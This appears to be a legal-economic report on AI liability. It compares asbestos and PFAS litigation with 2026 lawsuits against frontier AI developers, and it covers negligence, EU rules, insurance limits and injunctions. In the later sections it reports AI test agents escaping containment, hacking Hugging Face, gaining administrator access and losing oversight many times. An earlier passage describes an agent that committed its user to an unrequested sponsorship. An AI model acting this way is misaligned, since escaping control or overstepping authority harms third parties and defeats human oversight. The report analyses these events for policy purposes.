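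On 3 November 2026 3M agreed to pay up to $7.35 billion over nine years to people who say its chemicals made them ill. It expects 115,000 to 120,000 of them to be eligible. The company did not admit liability, and it can cancel the deal if too few claimants join. MPR News' *3M to pay $7 billion to settle ‘forever chemicals’ firefighting foam claims* (2026) reports that the total includes a $680 million reserve for future claims. That leaves an average of at most about $58,000 per eligible person before legal fees, less than a third of the average in the DuPont settlement.

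3M can afford its PFAS settlements. EconoTimes' *3M Agrees to a $7.35 Billion PFAS Injury Settlement Over Nine Years* (2026) gives the present value as $5.8 billion for the injury settlement and up to $10.3 billion for the water settlement. In the same week, 3M added $6 billion to its share buyback programme. Its share price rose 1.7% after the settlement announcement, probably only because investors had feared something worse. A 3M executive who foresaw both settlements in 1984 would have valued them at only about $380 million, discounting at that year's interest rate.

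The settlements probably fall well short of the cost of cleaning up. The largest one pays public water suppliers but doesn't cover private wells or contaminated soil, where PFAS will stay until someone removes them. In 2024 the EPA designated PFOA and a related chemical, PFOS, as hazardous substances under the Superfund law, which allows further suits over clean-up.

### Did litigation end production?

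Both companies eventually stopped making PFOA. 3M stopped first, announcing a phase-out in 2000, before DuPont had paid any substantial damages over the chemical. Shapira and Zingales trace the announcement to a 3M employee who had reported concerns to the regulator. Fear of future lawsuits may have played some part, but DuPont faced the same prospect and began making PFOA itself. It had more to lose by stopping, since its managers believed a very profitable business depended on the chemical.

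DuPont's exit is easier to connect with litigation. It stopped using PFOA by 2013, soon after the science panel reported and while thousands of people were preparing claims. Chicago Booth, the business school where Zingales teaches, says the company stopped "as lawsuits mounted". However, DuPont and seven other companies had already committed in 2006 to an EPA programme to eliminate PFOA by 2015.

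The lawsuits did much to bring about the EPA's involvement. Bilott sent the agency documents he had obtained from DuPont, and their release led to press coverage that put further pressure on regulators. The suits may therefore have done more to end the use of PFOA by exposing what DuPont knew than by making it pay. But DuPont replaced PFOA with GenX, another PFAS, whose long-term health effects are still unclear. If GenX turns out to be harmful, the victims may again have to wait decades for proof.

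The strongest sign of deterrence is 3M's complete exit from PFAS, which it announced in December 2022 and finished at the end of 2025. According to the company, the injury claims relate mainly to compounds it had phased out in the early 2000s, so stopping could do little to reduce what it owed for them. But it could limit future claims over the PFAS that 3M was still selling. The lawsuits were probably one reason among several, since regulators in the United States and Europe were also moving towards stricter limits and customers were looking for alternatives.

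## How far do these limits apply to frontier AI developers?

The makers of asbestos and PFAS could expect decades to pass before anyone sued them. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, can't count on such a long delay. A cyberattack does its damage within hours or weeks, and many other disasters that developers warn about could follow a model's release within a few years. At a discount rate of 8%, a dollar of damages due in three years is worth 79 cents today, compared with 10 cents if due in thirty. Executives who skipped a precaution would probably still be in their jobs when the company was sued.

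Unlike the asbestos manufacturers of the 1930s, AI developers have talked openly about the dangers. In October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed a prospectus for its first sale of shares to the public. Risks take up 93 of its 335 pages (CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes its warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". After telling investors this, a developer would struggle to convince a jury that nobody could have seen a disaster coming. But companies list risks freely in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from suits by disappointed investors, and a general warning reveals little about what tests of a particular model found.

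Liability deters a developer only if it can roughly predict what courts will decide, and courts take years to settle new questions. The American Law Institute's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* describes a project, begun in 2024, to draft principles for judges. Mark Geistfeld, who co-leads the project, said at the time that there were not yet enough decided cases to summarise. Megan Garcia's suit against Character.AI might have led to an appeal ruling, but the parties settled. Developers may well release several more generations of models before appeals courts say what the law requires of them.

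### What a claimant could argue

Suppose a criminal gets an AI model to write malicious software that shuts down the computers of fifty hospitals, and patients die. RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a 2024 primer by Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey, analyses how American tort law applies to harm on this scale, whether a model causes it or someone uses the model to cause it. The patients' families could bring three main claims against the developer.

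| Claim | What the families must show about the developer | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | It took less care than a reasonable developer would have | There are few settled standards of care |
| Product liability | It supplied a defective product | A court may not treat the model as a product, or its behaviour as a defect |
| Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities | Its activity stays highly dangerous even when everyone takes reasonable care | Courts rarely add new activities to the list |

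Negligence is the most flexible of the three. The families could point to tests that the developer skipped, safeguards that its rivals used, or warnings from its own staff. Matching its rivals would not be a complete defence. When California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over a cyberattack by its AI agents, the company replied that the suit targeted a problem of "every major AI lab", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). In ordinary negligence law, common practice is evidence of reasonable care but does not settle the question, so AI developers cannot rely on custom in the way that doctors can. In 1932, Judge Learned Hand held a tugboat company responsible for going to sea without working radios, although few of its competitors supplied them.

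A product liability claim would probably allege a defect in the model's design. The commentator Dean Ball explains in *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* that an influential 1998 summary of American law judges designs by weighing their risks against their usefulness, a test closer to negligence than to strict liability. In many states, the families would have to describe a safer design that the developer could have used. They would also have to persuade the court that a model is a product, since software makers have long avoided such suits. In Garcia's case, a federal judge in Florida let the product claims proceed in May 2025 to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. That was a preliminary trial court ruling, and it doesn't bind other courts.

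Product liability is especially ill-suited to harm a model does before anyone has bought it. While OpenAI was testing experimental models in July 2026, agents running on them broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Ramakrishnan's 2026 article *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* counts this kind of internal use among the gaps in product liability, along with the release of models for anyone to download. Negligence covers both, which is one reason he wants it to be the main basis for suits over frontier AI. His view may influence judges because he is the other scholar leading the American Law Institute's project.

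The third claim would not require the families to show carelessness. Courts apply it to blasting and to some storage of toxic chemicals, but have generally refused to extend it to the sale of handguns. It covers only activities that are not in common use, so a developer would argue that millions of people use AI models every day. The families would answer that only a handful of companies train the most powerful ones. Some scholars, including Gabriel Weil, favour strict liability for catastrophic AI harms, but a claimant today could not rely on a court accepting it.

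Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that much of the benefit from AI models goes to people who never pay the developer. Suppose a model would bring society $10 billion in benefits, of which the developer collects $2 billion, and that criminals would do $3 billion of harm with it even if the developer took every reasonable precaution. Under strict liability, the developer would lose $1 billion by releasing the model, so it would withhold the model and society would forgo a net gain of $7 billion. A negligence rule would let the developer release the model.

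The opposite mistake is also possible. If the benefits were only $2.5 billion, society would be better off without the model, but a developer liable only for negligence would still release it and collect its $2 billion. This is the problem of activity levels again. Which mistake is more likely depends on benefits and harms that are very hard to estimate in advance. Strict liability would also spare courts from deciding how much testing was enough, which even specialists disagree about.

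### Strangers, criminals and unexpected behaviour

Software companies usually limit their liability in the terms their customers accept, but the hospital patients never accepted any terms. In American law, anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical injury ordinarily owes a duty of reasonable care to the people it might injure. The families would therefore have a good chance of establishing that the developer owed the patients a duty, at least if the court concluded that the developer had helped create the risk.

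Businesses that lost only money would have a much harder time recovering damages. In 2019 the California Supreme Court rejected claims from businesses near Los Angeles that had lost income when a gas leak drove away their customers but suffered no injury or property damage. A cyberattack that stopped thousands of companies from trading could cause billions of dollars in losses that nobody could recover by suing for negligence. Ramakrishnan proposes extending the developer's duty to economic and emotional injuries when a model does something that would be serious wrongdoing if a person did it.

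Courts disagree more about liability for other people's crimes. In 1975 the California Supreme Court upheld a verdict against a radio station after two teenagers, racing each other to win its contest, forced another driver off the road. The station was liable because its contest had made reckless driving likely. In 2001, however, New York's highest court held that gun manufacturers owed no duty to people shot with illegally obtained handguns. The hospital families would argue that the developer was more like the radio station. Their case would be stronger if the developer had known from its own tests that the model could write such software and had released the model with weak safeguards. According to the RAND primer, states will probably differ on misuse, and a state legislature could bar some claims with a liability shield like the one proposed in Illinois.

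The harm must also have been foreseeable. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes a man who asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed on his behalf to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. Neither the man nor the developer could have predicted that deal, but both could have predicted that an agent with broad instructions might overstep them. Some scholars think this general foreseeability is enough. Yao accepts that it helps to establish a duty of care, but says courts would still need a way to divide the blame between a user who gave loose instructions and a developer whose agent did not ask for confirmation.

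California's AB 316 prevents a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability merely by arguing that the system acted autonomously. The claimant must still prove the rest of her case. To argue that the harm was foreseeable, she could draw on the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that in the preceding weeks OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped the testing environment. If the state can prove that, it will matter little that nobody predicted the exact target.

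### Proving the cause

The hospital families would have to prove that the developer's carelessness caused the deaths, not just that the criminal used its model. The developer could argue that the criminal would have found the same help elsewhere, or that the safeguard it left out would not have stopped him.

Suppose a developer omits a safeguard that would have stopped four in ten attacks, and ten attacks each cause $1 billion of harm. If nobody can tell which four the safeguard would have stopped, each attack would more likely than not have succeeded anyway. A court that applies the traditional rule therefore makes the developer pay nothing, although the safeguard would have prevented $4 billion of harm. Dewees described the same difficulty for pollution and lung cancer.

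Harm that a model does on its own raises a different difficulty, because even the developer may be unable to explain why the model did it. When a new car's brakes fail, product liability law sometimes lets a jury infer a defect without knowing exactly what went wrong. Ramakrishnan wants courts to adopt a similar rule in negligence, though claimants can't rely on it yet. If a model did something closely analogous to a crime or an intentional tort, the claimant could take her case to a jury without further evidence that the developer had been careless.

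In some ways the evidence is better than it was for asbestos. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can log what users ask and what the model does, and Yao would make these logs the main evidence. American claimants can also demand a company's internal documents, as Bilott did with DuPont. But when people download a model and run it on their own machines, the developer has no logs of what they do with it. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) add in *Catastrophic Liability* that many developers reveal too little about their testing and safety measures for outsiders to assign responsibility after an accident. They propose more thorough safety documentation, drawing on practice in nuclear energy and aviation software.

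The threat of a suit may discourage better documentation because it would help claimants. Ramakrishnan considers this one of liability's worst side effects, since society relies heavily on developers to discover what their models can do. An internal test showing that a model can plan a cyberattack might save lives if the developer acts on it, but it could also become a claimant's strongest evidence. An AI developer that feared liability would therefore have a reason, as DuPont had with PFOA, to avoid investigating the risks too closely.

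### The European rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, will make some of this easier for claimants in the European Union. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it expressly treats software as a product, including AI systems that people use over the internet. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused her injury, but not that the developer was careless. If a company builds another developer's model into its own product, that developer can be liable as the maker of a defective component.

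The directive also makes it easier to prove claims about opaque systems. A court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence and can presume that the product was defective if the developer refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect, or its causal link to the injury, is likely. A criminal's contribution to the harm does not reduce the developer's liability for a defective product. In the hospital example, this rule would help the families if the court found that the missing safeguard made the model defective.

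The 25-year cut-off for latent injuries could matter for psychological illness, which the directive covers if doctors recognise the condition.

The directive has gaps as well. Only individuals can claim, and only for certain losses such as injury, damage to private property and the destruction of personal data, so the hospitals could not use it to recover their lost income. Software that volunteers develop and share outside any commercial activity is exempt. Unless a member state decides otherwise, a developer can also escape liability by showing that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. That defence could matter for new kinds of AI behaviour, though a developer that had published warnings about the behaviour would find it harder to use.

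A second measure, the AI Liability Directive that the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped people who have to prove fault. Courts could have ordered disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presumed that a defendant's carelessness had caused what the system did. In February 2025 the Commission said it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A business that loses money through a failure caused by AI must therefore rely on contract or national negligence law.

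### Can the developers pay?

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asked whether a sudden liability of $20 billion would bankrupt the leading developers. He chose that figure because it is roughly the most cover a company can buy from commercial insurers. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could clearly pay that much. Using mid-2025 figures, Trout thought many of the start-ups could not, and he was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic. He works for a company that insures AI risks, though it did not fund the research.

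Anthropic has grown greatly since Trout put its yearly revenue at about $2 billion and its value at about $60 billion. In May 2026 it raised $65 billion from investors who valued it at $965 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) gives the company's revenue as $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $11.6 billion in the second and $16.8 billion in the third. At the end of June, Google and Berkshire Hathaway were the only non-bank companies with more cash than Anthropic. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March. Both companies could probably now survive a $20 billion judgment.

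But a high valuation does not guarantee that victims will collect. Investors value these companies for their expected profits, and a disaster that drove away customers would reduce those profits just as the claims arrived. Anthropic has also promised to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on computing power, so its suppliers would compete with victims for its assets if it went bankrupt. It reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but most of that presumably came from accounting items rather than operating costs, since it made its first operating profit in the second quarter.

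Insurance adds little. Trout found that developers' existing policies probably cover most small accidents, but he expects them to exclude warlike acts and failures of critical infrastructure, and to cap the payout on any one claim. Insurers have also begun to exclude AI risks more generally. Even an ordinary commercial dispute can exceed a developer's cover. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic's insurance did not cover all of a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. The company has advertised for someone to build its insurance programme "from the ground up" (Anthropic's *Head of Insurance & Business Risk*). The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources put the figure much lower.

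The largest developers can therefore pay for harms of a few billion dollars and probably for some much larger ones. The table compares a start-up that could pay victims $5 billion with a large developer that could pay $200 billion. Both figures are illustrative.

| Total harm | Share the start-up could pay | Share the large developer could pay |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 100% | 100% |
| $20 billion | 25% | 100% |
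| $1 trillion | 0.5% | 20% |
| $16 trillion | 0.03% | 1.25% |

In 2020 the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated that the covid pandemic would cost the United States roughly as much as the loss in the last row. Suppose the large developer's models have a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a disaster of that size, and a $100 million precaution would halve the chance. The precaution would prevent $800 million of expected harm a year but save the developer only $10 million in expected damages. For losses this large, one of the richest companies in the world has much the same weak incentive to take precautions as the storage company with $2 million.

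Anthropic acknowledges the problem in its prospectus. In a passage that Nolan quotes, the company says that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may have enough capacity for a catastrophic AI incident. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026), the company also says that insurers may lack the expertise. The statement is a legal disclosure and does not estimate how likely such an incident is, but it is consistent with Trout's figures. Trout puts the combined surplus of American property and casualty insurers, the capital they hold beyond their liabilities, at about $1.1 trillion. A $16 trillion loss would be more than fourteen times that amount.

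Trout concludes that limited assets are not the industry's main problem. He suspects that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would not behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident. This argument relies on intuition, and it considers only losses that insurers could cover, which leaves out the larger ones for which every developer is judgment-proof. For the smaller losses, though, he is probably right that other pressures matter more.

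### Safety research and the race

Weil wants liability to be the centrepiece of AI governance and describes himself as "probably as optimistic as anyone" about it, but *The limits of liability* (Weil, 2024) lists several problems that liability cannot solve. Some harms, such as the effect of AI misinformation on an election, are unlikely to give anyone a claim. Developers may move to countries with weaker liability, and governments that use AI may be immune from suit. If a harm would be too large for any court to enforce payment, courts could act only by punishing developers for smaller accidents that happen first, and there may not be any.

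The first problem on Weil's list is that safety research benefits companies that did not pay for it. Suppose a $200 million research project would make models safer and cut expected damages by $60 million for each of five developers. The project is worth doing because it would save them $300 million in total. But a developer that funded it alone would save only $60 million, and the other four could use the findings without paying once they were known. No developer would fund the project alone, even if all five were certain to pay for every harm they caused. Weil suggests prizes and public subsidies instead.

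Developers do fund and publish safety research, so the problem is not absolute. Some of this research also makes products more useful. Customers dislike models that invent facts, for instance, so a developer that reduces such errors gains an advantage over its rivals. Developers may also have motives besides profit. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of other people its conduct affects (Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026)).

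Trout expects the shortage to be worst in exploratory research on rare disasters, which is expensive and does little to attract customers. He cites a survey in which 70% of machine learning researchers said safety research should have higher priority. The survey measures researchers' opinions about the field as a whole, not how much any company underspends.

Competition between developers can also make a delay cost more than the liability it would avoid. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue averaged $5.6 billion a month. Suppose a developer of that size could spend an extra month testing a new model, but would lose a tenth of a month's revenue, or $560 million, to a rival that released first. If the testing would remove a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $100 billion disaster, it would save the developer $100 million in expected damages, assuming the developer could pay in full. The developer would therefore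 release the model without the extra testing. Even if running costs would have taken three quarters of the lost revenue, the delay would reduce profit by $140 million, which is still more than the expected damages avoided.

In this example, society should usually want the developer to wait. Most of the $560 million goes to the rival, whose customers still get a model. If using a slightly worse model for a month costs them $50 million, the delay costs society $50 million and prevents $100 million of expected harm. Even if the developer had to pay for the whole disaster, it would still take too little care. To make waiting worthwhile for the developer, a court would have to award more than five times the harm, or the rival would have to wait too.

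According to EconoTimes, Anthropic says in its prospectus that delaying or withholding a model for safety reasons may hurt its competitive position. Trout cites news reports of developers rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities, or finishing them only after release. Even rich developers face this commercial pressure. According to Williams, Anthropic needs yearly revenue of hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup what it has promised to spend on computing power.

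The race among developers can be dangerous even if they all mean well. Suppose five developers each decide independently whether a new kind of model is safe to release, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that it is. The chance that at least one releases it by mistake is about 23%. Liability gives a developer a reason to check its conclusion before acting on it, but a developer convinced that its model is harmless expects to pay no damages.

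## Can courts change what developers spend on safety before any harm occurs?

A court can affect a developer's safety spending before anyone gets hurt in two ways. The developer may take precautions because it expects a lawsuit if something goes wrong, or a judge may order it to change its practices. The prospect of a lawsuit fails to deter a developer that thinks its model is harmless or that could never pay for the harm. A judge can still order such a developer to change its practices, but someone first has to persuade the judge that the danger is real.

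### Acting in anticipation of a suit

A developer that expects to pay damages for break-ins by the AI agents it tests can compare the cost of monitoring the agents with the damages that monitoring would avoid, as the storage company did with its first precaution.

Lawyers and executives also react to what a jury might read. An executive might ignore an engineer's email warning that agents can escape from a testing environment until she imagines it as a court exhibit. She may then approve the repair, or ask staff to put less in writing, as DuPont's lawyers did over PFOA.

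Public warnings carry a similar risk. In September 2026 Florida's attorney general asked a state court to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent safeguards. He used the company's own safety warnings as evidence, according to Downing (2026), in *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI*. Stan (2026), in *Stop calling it safe*, quotes the motion's claim that the defendants "have asked the government to tie them to the mast". A developer that sees warnings used this way may warn the public less.

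Frontier developers publish policies that describe how they test their models and what safeguards they use. A developer that follows its policy can offer this to a jury as evidence of due care. If it breaks the policy, a claimant can use the breach as evidence of carelessness. In ordinary negligence law the breach is not proof, partly because courts do not want to penalise companies for setting themselves high standards. Under consumer protection law, misleading the public about a safeguard can be a violation even if nobody is injured. Developers therefore have more reason to follow the policies they publish, but the legal risk may also discourage them from making commitments.

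Anthropic and OpenAI are Delaware corporations, and Delaware law lets shareholders sue directors who make no good-faith effort to monitor a company's central risks. In 2019 the state's supreme court allowed such a suit against directors of the ice-cream maker Blue Bell, whose contaminated products had killed three people. In 2021 insurers paid $237.5 million to settle a similar suit against Boeing's directors over two crashes of its 737 MAX. Both suits followed deaths, but directors elsewhere can respond by setting up a safety committee before any harm occurs at their own companies. The Florida Attorney General is trying to hold Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, personally liable. If that succeeded, it would partly correct the incentives of managers who expect to leave before the company has to pay damages.

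### Has anticipation changed safety spending?

Nobody appears to have measured whether fear of liability has changed what frontier developers spend on safety. The most suggestive event is OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to pause training its most capable models. The company said it would not resume until those models had additional safeguards, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

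OpenAI announced the pause around the time of Florida's motion, but Downing reports the company as saying that it had already stopped the week before. Earlier legal pressure could still have contributed, since Florida had sued in June and California's attorney general was investigating OpenAI by early September. The break-in at Hugging Face in July could also have contributed, because it would have alarmed a responsible company even if nobody could sue over it.

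A proper study would need a measure of safety effort, such as the share of computing power used for safety work or the days of testing before each release. Developers seldom publish such figures, and the available ones are hard to interpret. Florida alleges that OpenAI devoted 1% to 2% of its computing power to safety after promising 20%, according to TokenFeed's *Florida sues OpenAI for building something that works too well*. The two percentages may not be shares of the same total, because OpenAI's 2023 promise covered only the computing power it had secured by then.

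The study would also need a comparison group. Akey and Appel could compare thousands of parent companies, but only a handful of companies train frontier models. Suppose one of five developers faces a major suit and then raises its safety spending more than the other four. Even if suits had no effect, the sued company would have a 1 in 5 chance of showing the largest increase. If two of the five were sued, the chance that both would show larger increases than the other three would still be 1 in 10. Comparing states with different laws would not help much either, since a developer generally trains one model for all of them.

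Internal records are more promising evidence. A memo approving a safety measure because of legal exposure, or rejecting one despite it, would be good evidence of whether liability had worked. Shapira and Zingales could study DuPont's decision only because lawsuits had forced the company to hand over its files, and the current suits may force AI developers to do the same. Until then, the best guide is probably Schwartz's finding that companies respond more to liability they have already incurred than to liability they anticipate. If this is also true of frontier AI developers, anticipated liability has some effect on them, but less than their first large judgment will.

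### What a judge needs before acting

An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it. A company that disobeys is in contempt of court and can face heavy fines. A final injunction comes after a trial, which may take years, so claimants often ask for a temporary one while the case is pending.

Federal courts grant temporary injunctions sparingly. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), a case about the effect of naval sonar on whales, the Supreme Court held that a claimant must show that irreparable harm is likely, not merely possible. She must also show that she will probably win at trial, that the balance of hardships favours her and that an order would serve the public interest. California's courts weigh the claimant's chance of winning against the harm each side would suffer while waiting for trial.

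The claimant also needs standing, meaning a sufficient stake in the dispute to bring it to court. In federal court, she must have suffered an injury or face an imminent one, the defendant must be responsible for it, and a court order must be able to remedy it. State courts can be more lenient. An attorney general usually has standing because the law authorises him to sue on the public's behalf.

To get a temporary injunction, private claimants must normally also post a bond to cover the defendant's losses if the order turns out to be wrong. Governments are generally exempt from this requirement. In the earlier example, a one-month delay in release cost the developer $560 million in revenue, and few nonprofits could guarantee even a small fraction of that.

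The threat of an injunction can lead a developer to spend more on safety when the threat of damages would not. The $100 million precaution against a $16 trillion disaster in the previous section saved the developer only $10 million in expected damages. Suppose skipping it also raises the yearly chance of a court-ordered pause by two percentage points, and a pause would cost the developer $5 billion. The precaution then saves another $100 million in expected losses, bringing the total to $110 million, which is more than it costs. The developer would bear the full cost of a pause because it would still be solvent when the judge ordered it.

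The threat of a court-ordered pause can lead developers to spend more on safety only if judges are more likely to stop careless developers than careful ones. If judges would stop all developers alike, spending more on safety would not reduce a developer's risk of a pause.

### Small chances of enormous harm

Requiring that harm be likely works badly for catastrophes. A 60% chance of losing $1 million meets the requirement but a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $100 billion does not, even though the expected loss is $600,000 in the first case and $100 million in the second.

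In 1986 the federal judge Richard Posner proposed a formula that takes the size of the harm into account. A court should grant a temporary injunction if

P · H₁ > (1 − P) · H₂,

where P is the chance that the claimant will win at trial, H₁ is the harm she would suffer without the order, and H₂ is the harm the defendant would suffer with it.

The formula fails if anyone can put an enormous number into it. Suppose someone asks a judge to stop a physics experiment that might destroy the Earth, and the delay would cost $1 billion. If the claimant has a 10% chance of winning, H₁ must exceed $9 billion. At $10 million a life, the deaths of eight billion people would be a loss of $80,000 trillion, so about a 1 in 9 million chance of destroying the Earth would be enough. A claimant could plausibly allege a risk that small from almost any new technology, and the defendant could hardly disprove it.

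Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho brought a very similar case in 2008. They asked a federal court in Hawaii to delay the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because they feared it might create a black hole or some other object that would destroy the planet. CERN, the laboratory that runs it, replied that cosmic rays had been causing more energetic collisions for billions of years without destroying the Earth or the Sun.

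The American courts never decided who was right. The trial judge dismissed the case because the United States had paid for less than a tenth of the collider, too little for its environmental review law to apply. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2010 because a speculative fear does not give a claimant standing. It added that the American government did not control the collider and so could not have prevented the alleged harm.

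Germany's constitutional court addressed the underlying problem more directly when it rejected a similar complaint that year. It held that the complainant had to give a coherent account of how the experiment could cause the feared harm, however large that harm was. This is a sensible answer to the weakness in Posner's formula. A judge should first ask for evidence of a mechanism, and weigh the size of the harm only if there is some.

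*Reserve Mining v. EPA* (1975) shows what a court can do when it has such evidence. Reserve Mining processed iron ore in Minnesota and discharged 67,000 tons of waste rock into Lake Superior every day. The waste contained asbestos-like fibres, which reached the drinking water of Duluth and other towns. Asbestos had killed workers who inhaled large amounts of it, but nobody knew whether drinking small amounts was dangerous.

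In April 1974, after a 139-day trial, Judge Miles Lord ordered the plant to stop its discharges at once, which meant closing it and putting about 3,000 people out of work. An appeals court suspended his order within two days. In its full decision the following year, the court held that the evidence did not show that harm was more likely than not, but did give reasonable cause for medical concern. It therefore ordered the company to end the discharges, but gave it time to build a disposal site on land. The discharges continued until 1980.

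The court gave the company time because it considered the probability and severity of harm and the cost of closing the plant. The company could have gone on using the lake if the court had required proof that harm was likely, and the court would have upheld the closure if it had considered only the worst case. Later studies found no clear rise in cancer in Duluth from the water, so the order may have prevented little harm at a cost of more than $300 million. The order could still have been reasonable given what the court knew in 1975.

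The appeals court also had a statute to apply, in which Congress had authorised courts to act against water pollution that endangered health, even without proof that anyone would fall ill. Judges have no equivalent statute for dangerous AI models.

| | Large Hadron Collider | Lake Superior | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of danger | Theoretical arguments, with cosmic rays as evidence against | Similar fibres had killed workers at higher doses | AI agents have broken into computers, without catastrophic results |
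| Operator's own view | No danger | No danger | Developers warn of possible catastrophe |
| Law behind the suit | Environmental review law | Law against pollution that endangers health | General laws on unfair business practices and nuisance |

Frontier AI resembles the Lake Superior case more than the collider case, because the danger has already appeared on a small scale. But inferring from a break-in that AI could end humanity takes several uncertain steps, compared with one for inferring that swallowed asbestos is dangerous because inhaled asbestos is.

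### The nonprofits' suit

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits (Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI) sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco. The nonprofits want a court order barring the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than the best they had on that date. According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), they also want to stop the companies from letting AI systems direct research into more capable ones.

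They rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that they call unlawful:

- letting AI systems improve themselves
- developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence
- deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks
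- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

These claims differ a good deal in legal strength. Statutes already prohibit hacking, though a claimant may have to prove intent, which is difficult when an AI agent acted without instructions. No statute prohibits developing artificial general intelligence, so the nonprofits argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the public.

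Much of their evidence comes from the defendants. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* cites the estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of about a 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". It also cites a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity", and Anthropic's warning to investors about uninsurable losses. Wagner and Sancho had no such evidence, since the people running the collider said it was safe. But Amodei's estimate is an opinion about AI as a whole over an unstated period. It is weak evidence of whether the next model from any of the five companies will cause harm soon, which a judge would want to know before issuing an order.

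The complaint also alleges smaller incidents in which AI agents tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, got into an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. Given these incidents, most judges would find future break-ins likely enough. The incidents make a stronger case for an order to contain and monitor agents than for an order to stop developing new models.

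Standing will probably be disputed early. Private claimants under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property because of the practice they challenge. In 2023 the California Supreme Court held that an organisation can meet this requirement by spending its own resources to respond to a threat to its existing mission, as long as the spending is separate from the lawsuit. This explains why the nonprofits in ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) allege that they had to divert resources from other planned work. They can claim lost staff time as an injury before any catastrophe occurs.

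As of 13 November, Bot Mutiny had found no response from any defendant and no ruling. A complete freeze seems unlikely. But unlike an order against a single developer, an order binding all five defendants would prevent any of them from gaining customers while another waited. It would not bind developers in China or elsewhere.

### California's suit over the Hugging Face break-in

Four days later, California sued OpenAI over an attack that had already happened. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing experimental models with some of their usual safeguards removed. According to the California Attorney General, agents running on the models reached the public internet and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days, with hundreds of agents coordinating their actions. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the agents used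 stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. OpenAI says it did not learn of the attack until Hugging Face told it days later.

The state's main allegations are that OpenAI deceived the public by promising secure testing environments and constant oversight while breaking its internal policies, and that its testing is a public nuisance because it endangers anyone who relies on a connected computer. The California Attorney General says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. In one incident, agents gained administrator access to OpenAI's own critical systems.

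The deception claim looks stronger, because a court can decide it by comparing what OpenAI said with what it did. The nuisance claim is less certain, since OpenAI can argue that a break-in at one company is a private wrong and does not interfere with a public right. But California's courts have read nuisance law broadly. In 2017 an appeals court upheld an order for three companies to pay for removing lead paint from older homes, because they had promoted it for indoor use while knowing it was dangerous. That order protected children who had not yet been poisoned. Other states are more cautious, and in 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court threw out a $465 million nuisance award against Johnson & Johnson over opioids.

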